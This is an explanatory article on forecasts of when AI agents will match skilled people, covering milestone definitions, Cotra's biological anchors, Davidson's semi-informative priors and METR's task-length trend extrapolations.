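# When will AI agents match skilled people? The forecasts for 2027 to 2035 and the case for a wait of decades or a century

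## What the forecasts are about and how to read them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools, with little human direction. A programmer can ask one to fix a bug in a large program, and the agent will read the files, change the code, run the tests and try again until they pass. Forecasts of when such agents will match skilled people, often called AI timelines, run from 2027 to past 2100. Some of that spread comes from disagreement about how hard the remaining problems are, but much of it arises because forecasters are predicting different events or readers are comparing different kinds of numbers.

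AI agents already often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering), Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, expected that by the end of 2026 agents would succeed half the time on some tasks that would take a person years, provided the result is easy to check and the work needs few new ideas. It expected 90% reliability only on tasks that would take a person hours or days. An employer who wants to stop checking the work needs that higher reliability. So the forecasts concern agents that can replace skilled people by doing the whole job, including the parts that nobody has spelled out and no test can grade.

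### How current agents work

Developers first pretrain a language model, a large neural network, by having it repeatedly predict the next fragment of text and adjusting its internal numbers to improve the predictions. This gives the model broad knowledge but not much ability to complete a job. Reinforcement learning improves that ability by having the model attempt tasks that a computer can score, such as writing programs that must pass tests, and making the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), thinks that companies' heavy scaling of reinforcement learning since 2024 plausibly explains the faster progress since then. He also expected the boost to fade once reinforcement learning takes up most of the training computation.

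Agents also use computation while they answer. A "reasoning" model writes out long intermediate working before it acts, and more working usually gives better results but costs more. The *2025 impact report* (2026) from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, links the faster benchmark gains of 2025 to such models. Ordinary software called the scaffold passes the model's commands to a terminal or a browser, returns the results as new text, and repeats the cycle. The model's internal numbers normally stay fixed throughout, so it retains what it learns during a task only in text that it can reread.

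AI progress can come from bigger training runs or from better methods, and forecasters use effective compute to measure both on one scale. The AI Futures Project calculates it by multiplying training computation by software efficiency, the factor by which better methods cut the computation needed for a given result. If a company trains with four times the computation, and its new methods need only a third as much for the same result, effective compute rises twelvefold.

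The phrase "the same result" hides a difficulty, since someone has to say when two models are equally capable. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is one answer. It combines 41 benchmarks into a single number, using a method from educational testing that compares students who sat different exams. Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α. As Epoch AI sets it out, the expected score is

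expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score rises as capability increases. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model that moves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Epoch estimates capability, difficulty and slope from benchmark scores alone, without assumptions about computation or release dates.

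Only differences between ECI values are meaningful, because Epoch AI fixed the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point increase corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task that an agent can finish, as measured by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. The index also has the weaknesses of the benchmarks it combines. Developers can tune a model for well-known benchmarks, and a high score on them doesn't show that the model can do a job.

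### The milestones, from least to most demanding

Most public discussion uses the term AGI (artificial general intelligence), which is close to useless for comparing dates because its definitions vary so much. *A Definition of AGI*, a paper by researchers from some thirty institutions, defines it as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The AI company Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI" and sets a far higher bar. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the company describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and works through tasks of hours, days or weeks as a smart employee would, asking for clarification when necessary. Two people could therefore agree about every technical fact and still date AGI a decade apart. For this reason, the AI Futures Project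 largely stopped using the term and defined narrower milestones.

The nearest of these is the Automated Coder (AC). The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Under the technical definition in the group's model, an AI placed in a present-day company with no human coders must keep the work moving as fast as human coders would without any AI, using at most 5% of the company's computation. Both definitions compare AI alone with people alone. A company could therefore reach the milestone and still employ engineers, because engineers working with AI might do better than either alone.

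Besides coding, research requires choosing a direction, picking experiments and learning from the results, a skill that the AI Futures Project calls research taste. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) must qualify as an Automated Coder and also have this skill. In a present-day AI company, using 1% of the company's computation, its research taste would match that of the human researchers there if they were all as skilled as the best one. At that point AI can run AI research without people.

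Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is a milestone that extends beyond work at AI companies. Such a system is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States. It need not do all these jobs at once, but it must be able to do any 10% of them using half of the country's AI computation. The forecasters describe the step in their forecast from AI research skills to general skills as very rough, so their dates for TED-AI deserve less trust than their dates for the Automated Coder.

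The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly polls AI experts and forecasters with strong track records, uses a definition of AGI that is about as demanding as TED-AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, in every primarily non-physical occupation. The system must do this on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labor. A system could meet either definition without meeting the other, because TED-AI has to match top experts but can fail at one remote job in twenty, while the panel's AGI can fall short of top experts but must cover every primarily non-physical occupation within the cost limit.

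The two remaining milestones come from surveys of AI researchers. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as machines that, without human help, can do every task to a higher standard and at a lower cost than people can. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is reached when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers gave even odds of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL only by 2116, although in principle FAOL should be no harder, since occupations consist of tasks. FAOL comes last here only because of that later date.

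Of the six milestones, only HLMI and FAOL include physical work such as plumbing, surgery and picking fruit. A forecaster who expects robots to lag well behind software can therefore accept an early date for TED-AI and a late one for HLMI without contradiction.

Feasibility also differs from adoption. AI Impacts told its respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore aspects of tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. A machine could meet this standard even if employers hesitated to use it, regulators banned it, or there were too few chips to run it widely. Redwood Research makes the point about chips when discussing Anthropic's "powerful AI", which could do the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs but perhaps not all of them at the same time. Most of these milestones could therefore be reached without any unusual change in that year's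 employment statistics. The panel's definition of AGI comes closest to a market test, because it requires someone to be selling the system at an acceptable price.

### How to read a date

A careful forecaster spreads probability over many years, but a headline reports only one, which may be the mode, the median or the mean. The mode is the most likely year. The median is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. The mean is the average of the possible dates, weighted by their probabilities. These can be far apart when the distribution is lopsided, as in this invented forecast.

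| Year of arrival | Chance in each year | Chance for the row | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2028 | 12% | 12% | 17% |
| 2029 | 10% | 10% | 27% |
| 2030 | 8% | 8% | 35% |
| 2031 | 6% | 6% | 41% |
| 2032 | 5% | 5% | 46% |
| 2033 | 5% | 5% | 51% |
| 2034–2040 | 3% | 21% | 72% |
| 2041–2060 | 0.8% | 16% | 88% |
| 2061–2100 | 0.2% | 8% | 96% |
| 2101–2200 | 0.04% | 4% | 100% |

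The mode is 2028, although the chance of arrival by the end of that year is only 17%. The median is 2033. The mean is about 2043, but it depends heavily on the latest dates. Moving the last 4% into the row for 2061–2100 would lower the mean by almost three years without changing the mode or the median. This is why forecasters seldom quote a mean. A forecast that gives any weight to "never" has no mean at all.

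Newspapers have missed this difference. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, places its decisive events in 2027, which was close to its authors' most likely year. When the group released a new model at the end of 2025, several newspapers compared that most likely year with the new model's output at median settings and reported a large delay. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) shows that, compared like with like, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

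Real forecasts have the same shape as the invented one. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, another of the model's authors, gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. The first two dates are five years apart and the last two more than fifty.

Part of the reason is that an event that has not happened yet cannot arrive earlier than now, but it can always arrive later. Uncertainty about the speed of progress also stretches the late side. Suppose the milestone is six units of progress away and the best guess is one unit a year, or six years in total. Doubling the speed would bring the date three years closer, while halving it would push the date back six years. The AI Futures Project also sees a significant chance that growth in the inputs will slow as companies reach limits on chip production, energy and investment, in which case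 each further unit would take longer. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing a single parameter in the AI Futures Model, which governs whether successive doublings of task length get easier, could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

The same distribution also gives a hazard rate, which is the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. In the table, the hazard rate for 2028 is 12% divided by the 95% chance that the event has not happened before then, or about 13%. For 2041 it is 0.8% divided by the remaining 28%, or about 3%. A falling hazard rate is reasonable if the inputs are slowing, and also because years of failure are evidence that the problem is hard. Even a constant hazard rate leaves a long tail. At 10% a year, there is a 35% chance that the event has not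 happened after ten years and a 12% chance that it has not happened after twenty.

A median also moves later as time passes without the milestone. If a forecaster holds exactly the probabilities in the table and the milestone hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, half of the remaining 83% falls by 2036. The median is then three years later, even though the forecaster hasn't changed their mind. A median that keeps moving later can be a sign of bad forecasting, but some of the shift comes from this arithmetic.

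Forecasts also come with conditions, which people tend to leave out when they repeat a date. The LEAP panel's median of 2050 for AGI covers only futures in which AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Including the other futures moves the 50% point to the later 2050s. AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that science continues without major negative disruption. Other forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown, so they estimate when something will be technically possible and leave out pauses and restrictive laws. To predict what will actually happen, a reader has to add a view about politics. Someone who accepts the table but sees a one in four chance of an immediate halt that adds ten years to every date should move the median from 2033 to 2038. If governments do impose a halt, that doesn't make the original forecast wrong, because its condition no longer holds.

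Some forecasts don't state a probability. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, but elsewhere it used words closer to "could". Redwood Research read this as a chance of roughly 50%, and put its own estimate at around 6%. If powerful AI does not appear by then, Redwood will have given that outcome a 94% chance, against 50% for a forecaster at even odds, so the miss would favor Redwood's estimate by a factor of less than two.

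## Estimating the date from the brain's computation and from past research efforts

In 2020 language models could complete a line of code but not do a programmer's job, so forecasters had no record of agents' work to extrapolate. Two researchers at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that makes grants on risks from AI, looked for other evidence. Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a model as capable as a human brain, and when a company could afford it. Tom Davidson asked how long ambitious research projects usually take. Cotra's median estimate was about 2050, while Davidson gave AGI only a 20% chance of arriving by 2100.

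### From the brain to a training run

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates when transformative AI (TAI) will arrive, defined as AI that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Economic growth would jump from about 3% a year to about 30%. TAI is defined by its effects rather than its skills, but Cotra had in mind a model that could do almost everything remote workers do, which is close to TED-AI.

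A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Cotra's central estimate was that a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as many per second, because the network designs of 2020 seemed less efficient than the brain.

Next she estimated how many parameters, the internal values that training adjusts, the model would have. In typical networks each parameter accounts for 1 to 100 operations every time the network runs. To keep pace with human speech and reactions, a model would have to run between once every ten seconds and ten times a second. On these assumptions it would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

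Larger models need more examples to learn from, so the cost of training is

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per second of experience, and P is its number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of training examples. Cotra put α at around 0.8, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many examples. H is the effective horizon length, the number of seconds of experience in each example.

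### Why a longer horizon costs more

Horizon length is roughly how much experience a model must go through before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. For a model that predicts the next word, it is about a second. A model that runs a company might have to work for months before the results of its decisions are clear. Each training example would then contain months of computation, and the model would still need just as many.

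Cotra estimated the cost of training a small model to learn unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does. She assumed that the model has 3 billion parameters and runs at 10¹¹ FLOP per second, which puts it between a bee's brain and a mouse's, and that learning a game takes an hour. By the formula, the training run needs 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about $200 million at 2020 prices. Training the same model would cost about $56,000 if one second of play were enough to judge each attempt, and about $1.8 trillion if judging an attempt took a year.

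Cotra had reason to expect long horizons because she thought a transformative model would have to pick up new skills on the job about as efficiently as people do. Standard training is far less efficient. GPT-3 read the equivalent of 3,000 years of text, and AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, practiced for 400,000 years of game time, while human professionals train for a few years. One remedy is to train a model to learn, so that it finds a better way to learn than the one its designers wrote, but then each training example is a whole episode of mastering a skill. Evolution shaped the human ability to learn by selecting among whole lives, so Cotra took the length of a generation, months or years, as the naive estimate of the horizon.

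There are ways around this. People can reward behavior they expect to have good results later, as adults do when they praise a child for finishing homework. A model can also learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together. The long-range part of a task may also be simple enough to learn from few examples. OpenAI's system for the game Dota beat human players with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty, because its fast tactical play made up for mediocre strategy.

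Most jobs mix short-range and long-range skills, and the average horizon depends heavily on the proportions. Cotra tried a simple model with skills that take from one second to about 32 years, each ten times as long as the one before. A fixed share of the training examples goes to the shortest skills, the same share of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. She called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

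This horizon affects how much computation training takes. It differs from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a trained agent can finish. A model could learn from short examples and still carry out long tasks.

### The anchors and the dates they give

Cotra was unsure which horizon to use, so she split the possibilities into three ranges and treated each as a separate hypothesis, or "anchor". Her three other anchors are based on different biological quantities.

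The lifetime anchor is the computation one brain performs from birth to age 32, which is 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for 10⁹ seconds, or 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000 because existing models already needed far more experience than a person gets in a lifetime. She also relied on a brief comparison by her colleague Paul Christiano, which suggested that human technologies cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture as their natural counterparts.

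For the evolution anchor, she added up the computation in the nervous systems of our ancestors since the first neurons. She assumed a typical population of 10²¹ creatures over 10¹⁶ seconds, each with a tiny worm's nervous system doing 10⁴ FLOP a second. The genome anchor keeps the brain-sized computation but cuts the parameters to 750 million, the number of bytes in the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched through compact genomes instead of whole brains, and researchers might be able to do the same.

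| Anchor | Main assumption | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles one human upbringing | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Examples last 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as bytes in the genome, with examples that last years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Examples last 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Examples last 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
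| Evolution | Training repeats the work of natural selection | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | Training needs more than evolution did | – | 10% |

Each median is the middle of a wide distribution. Cotra cut off the low ends, reasoning that if AlphaStar's level of computation were enough, some company would already have built a transformative model. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸. For the last row, she assumed TAI would not arrive this century.

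The other half of the calculation estimates when someone could afford the computation. As Epoch AI summarizes the assumptions, better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and hardware prices would halve about every two and a half years until they had fallen a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. This gave a chance of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052 that Cotra rounded to 2050. Nearly half of the remaining 22% comes from the 10% in the table's last row, which is a judgment.

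### The move to 2040

Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gave TAI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, and moved her median to 2040. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could automate science in general. The biggest change in 2022 was that she thought automating most of AI research would be enough, because much faster AI research would soon produce systems that could do the rest.

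This change also led Cotra to assume a shorter horizon. AI research consists largely of writing code and running experiments, and a model might speed it up without learning unfamiliar skills efficiently. Cotra had seen little evidence that long-horizon training had come to need less computation, but she now thought the first transformative systems might not need such training. She gave significant weight to a horizon of about one second, like that of a language model, compared with a median of 32 seconds in her old short-horizon anchor.

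*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* also corrected Cotra's estimate of the price of computation, since a dollar in 2020 had bought nearly ten times as much as she had assumed. She also expected profits from early AI products to draw in more research money, and AI to speed up some of the research. But her estimate of the yearly chance of transformative AI (TAI) dropped sharply after 2040, because she doubted that spending could keep growing so fast if it hadn't produced TAI by then.

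She gave TAI only a 10% chance of arriving by around 2026, so the fact that it had not arrived by December 2026 is weak evidence against her forecast.

### Which inputs were wrong

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning about the dangers of AI, rejected the whole method in an essay and expected AI sooner. He didn't trust the anchors. He also thought that if scaling up the methods of 2020 would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a better approach before then, which would make the calculation irrelevant.

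Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism targeted assumptions the report did not make. He valued the method for bounding the date rather than pinpointing it. That defense concedes a good deal to Yudkowsky, who was arguing for an earlier date. If training one enormous model is the brute-force route, then its date is closer to an upper bound, and TAI should arrive somewhat earlier than Cotra's median.

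*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, provides the most useful check on the report by comparing Cotra's inputs with measurements from 2020 to 2025. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra had assumed 3.6-fold. Her estimates of spending and hardware prices were close, but she didn't account for companies running each training job for longer. Her main error was in algorithms, which became about three times as efficient each year instead of 1.3 times. That error accounts for roughly three-quarters of the shortfall, measured in orders of magnitude.

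Cotra's figure for algorithms came mainly from one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower pace because researchers can optimize directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative task. Algorithms for frontier models actually improved faster than the study had suggested. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist criticized her for that, and Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organization Apollo Research correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. Hobbhahn also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for algorithmic progress and hardware prices instead of ranges. Cotra had published a spreadsheet so that readers could try other inputs, as Hadshar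 and the Forecasting Research Institute later did with superforecasters' estimates.

Faster growth also reduces the delay that a long horizon causes. Starting from GPT-3 and assuming that growth never slows, effective compute would reach the medians of the three horizon anchors in about these years:

| Anchor | Growth of 3.6-fold a year | Growth of 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 2034 | 2027 |
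| Medium horizon | 2040 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2046 | 2034 |

Cotra's own dates were later than those in the middle column because she expected growth to slow after 2025. Someone who is sure that agents need long-horizon training should expect to wait about twelve years longer at the slower rate and seven years longer at the faster one. Astral Codex Ten plays down the choice of horizon because a model with only the medium anchor gives almost the same date as the full mixture. The dates are close because the high and low anchors cancel out in the average, so the choice still matters to anyone who has a view about which anchor is right.

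The post also rules out the short horizon because agents can already do tasks that take people seconds. This confuses two meanings of "horizon", the length of the tasks an agent can do and the length of the examples it learns from. Cotra's short-horizon anchor concerns a brain-sized model that learns from short examples, and on these figures effective compute reaches the anchor's median only around 2027.

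One input was wrong in the other direction. A 2022 study known as Chinchilla found that the number of training examples should grow in direct proportion to the number of parameters, so α should have been 1 instead of 0.8. Cotra's method sets the model's size by comparison with the brain, so this correction increases the training data required and makes the predicted date later. In the discussion below *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, one reader found it odd that discovering a more efficient way to train could delay the date. Another suggested that a much smaller model might be enough, since a computer, unlike a person, can read the entire internet. If that is right, the brain is a poor guide to the model size required, and Yudkowsky was right to distrust the anchors.

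In 2023 Davidson published a version of Cotra's model in which AI speeds up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's version and got 2030. His correction changes only how quickly computation becomes available. The estimate of how much computation a transformative model needs is about as uncertain as it was in 2020, and the only real test is to build one. No one has done so, and Yudkowsky's new approach has not appeared either. Astral Codex Ten's verdict that Cotra's date was about twenty years too late therefore can't yet be confirmed.

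### Treating AGI as a long research project

The basic form of Davidson's earlier work, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), needs no estimate of the brain's computation. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and who learns each year how much effort has gone into the field and that AGI has not arrived. He then considered what chance this person should give AGI by some later date. Davidson defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money.

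Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate the chance of success from a record of past trials. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2). If each year of research is a trial, the 64 failures up to 2020 give AGI a 1/66 chance of arriving in the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036. But the rule assumes even odds of success in the first year, so in 1956 it would have given AGI a 91% chance of arriving within ten years, which is absurd for such an ambitious project.

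Davidson kept the updating and replaced the starting point. In the more general formula,

chance of success in the next trial = 1 / (N + n/v)

where 1/N is the chance of success in the first trial and n is the number of failures since. The remaining term, v, is the number of "virtual successes", which controls how quickly failure lowers the estimate. Laplace's rule has N = 2 and v = 1. Davidson usually kept v at 1 and looked to history for N.

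The most relevant comparison was with ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field had tried to build. Davidson listed 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, Davidson conservatively estimated a 25% chance of success within a century, or 1/300 in the first year. The rarity of inventions that transform work and society suggested a first-year chance below 1/130. Notable mathematical conjectures had been resolved at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year, though Davidson considered this the least informative comparison. Davidson called all these arguments weak and used them together to estimate a first-year chance between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as the central value.

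With that value, 64 years of failure lower the annual chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 4%. The update is small because a person who started at 1/300 already expected a long wait. Anyone who argues for a much lower chance therefore has to claim that AGI looked extremely hard from the beginning, because the years of failure since 1956 aren't enough to justify it.

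The long tail follows from the same formula. When v is 1, the chance that AGI has not arrived n years after 1956 is (N − 1)/(N − 1 + n). For someone in 2020 who accepts the central value, AGI has an 18% chance of arriving by 2100 and a 33% chance by 2200, and it doesn't reach 50% until about 2383. The annual chance starts low and falls with each year that AGI doesn't arrive. If it stayed at its 2020 value of 1/364, the 50% point would come about 110 years earlier. The tail is so heavy that the average waiting time is infinite.

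Calendar years may be the wrong unit for a trial, since the AI field has been growing quickly. Davidson also counted each 1% increase in total researcher-years as a trial. AI research papers had been increasing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for the number of researchers in American research as a whole, so more trials occurred each year and the chance by 2036 rose to 8%. Counting each 1% increase in the computation behind the largest AI system raised the chance to 15%. The final estimates combine these versions and include some chance that AGI is impossible.

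| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in the first calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Chance of AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

One commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a guide to the report, called the approach useless because AGI research has no clear-cut "first trial" to assign a probability to. Davidson had partly anticipated this objection. A forecaster can start with the chance of success over several decades and work back to the first trial, so it makes little difference whether a trial lasts a month or a year. Davidson also tested models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These gave much lower chances of success than the simpler model in the early years, but after a few decades the results were within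 a factor of two of each other.

A more serious limitation is that the method deliberately ignores how close current systems are to AGI. In 2021 Davidson thought this made the near-term chances too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. AI systems have improved so much since then that the same omission probably makes the estimates too low. In the calendar-year version, six more years without AGI lower the annual chance from 1/364 to 1/370, just as they would have if AI had made no progress since 2020. Davidson intended the result as a starting point to be revised using other evidence, and a 20% chance by 2100 makes sense only as an estimate made before looking at what AI systems can do.

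## METR's measure of how long a task an agent can finish

METR tracks the length of the tasks that AI systems can already finish, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. This time horizon has grown exponentially since 2019, and extending the trend gives an estimate of when it would reach a month or a year of work.

### How METR calculates a horizon

METR's main suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours. In a typical task, the agent has to write a working function or train a classifier, and a program scores the result.

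To time a task, METR pays professionals to do it as fast as they can. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives a slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half.

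Each agent then attempts each task about six times, and every attempt passes or fails. METR fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of task length. The formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, while h and β are the values that best fit the agent's record. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). An agent with an h of eight hours and a β of 1 should succeed on 67% of four-hour tasks and 33% of sixteen-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon is two hours. If β were 0.7, the 50% horizon would still be eight hours, but the 80% horizon would be 66 minutes.

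To estimate the confidence interval, METR repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the tasks and attempts, then measures how much the result varies.

The horizon measures how long a task would take a person, not how long the agent spends working. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of two-hour tasks overall, but its odds vary from task to task. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also warns that its task times reflect people new to a project. Someone who already knows the project would usually need less time than a new hire or a freelancer.

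### From 50 minutes to 16 hours

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025). The best agent at the time, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR predicted that if the trend continued, agents would be able in less than a decade to independently complete a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks.

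In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and rescored 14 models. The doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, though METR had to reuse its old scores for the earliest models. Measured from 2023, the doubling time was 131 days, compared with 165 on the old suite, and measured from 2024 it was 89 days. A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows about 3.6-fold in a year, compared with sevenfold for a doubling time of 131 days and seventeenfold for 89 days.

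Some of the extra speed came from the choice of tasks. On the new suite, the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper even though the models hadn't changed. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, so four months is a reasonable round number.

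Agents' horizons soon became too long for the new suite to measure reliably, too. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of 12 hours, about twice that of GPT-5.2 two months earlier. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Mythos Preview was the last model added to that version of the chart.

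### Extending the line to a month and a year

Mythos Preview is therefore the natural starting point for an extrapolation, with a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success and about 3 hours at 80%. A working month is 167 hours and a working year is 2,000. Reaching a target takes log₂(target/start) doublings, so reaching a working month at 50% success takes log₂(167/16), or 3.4 doublings. Counting from the middle of April 2026, that would take 13.5 months, until May 2027, if each doubling takes four months, and almost two years, until April 2028, if each takes seven. The same calculation gives the other dates.

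| Horizon reached | Doublings needed | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month at 50% | 3.4 | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| Working year at 50% | 7.0 | August 2028 | May 2030 |
| Working month at 80% | 5.8 | March 2028 | September 2029 |
| Working year at 80% | 9.4 | May 2029 | October 2031 |

The doubling time affects the dates more than the starting point does. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the confidence interval for Mythos Preview's 50% horizon as 8.5 to 55 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, starting from 8.5 hours would make the dates in the first two rows less than four months later, and starting from 55 hours would make them about seven months earlier. If it doubles every seven months instead, it would reach a working year 21 months later at 50% success and 28 months later at 80%. The 80% starting point is also uncertain.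 The writer and investor Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts it at 4 hours, which would make the dates in the last two rows two or three months earlier.

A larger correction accounts for the speed of the people METR timed. Naam reports estimates that an expert in the field can be up to ten times as fast as they were. If the expert is ten times as fast, a year of the expert's work would count as 20,000 hours on METR's scale, and the length of task agents can finish would have to double another 3.3 times. Agents would then reach that length at 80% success between mid-2030 and late 2033.

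It is also unclear what would count as a 2,000-hour task. METR counts only coherent pieces of work that can't easily be split up, so a thousand separate one-hour math problems are still one-hour tasks. Few people spend a year alone on a single problem with a complete written brief and an automatic score. The suite used to measure Mythos Preview had no task longer than 30 hours, so the dates in the table come from extending the trend line far beyond the longest task tested.

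### What higher reliability costs

When Mythos Preview's score came out, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that 50% success is a low bar and that nobody had data for 95% or 99%. The philosopher Toby Ord had proposed a simple way to estimate such figures in 2025. Ord supposed that an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, with task time measured in human minutes. An agent that gets through one hour half the time would then get through two hours a quarter of the time, just as a radioactive sample halves and halves again:

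chance of success = (1/2)^(t/h)

For an 80% chance of success, t = h × log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32h, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. By the same formula, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. If horizons double every four months, agents would become 99% reliable at tasks of a given length about two years after they first completed half of them.

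Measured 80% horizons are shorter than this. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, they were about a fifth of the 50% horizons. GPT-5 scored 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to figures tdo (2025) posted on the forum LessWrong in *tdko's Shortform*. Mythos Preview's ratio is about the same. Claude Opus 4.5's ratio was lower, at less than a tenth, with horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

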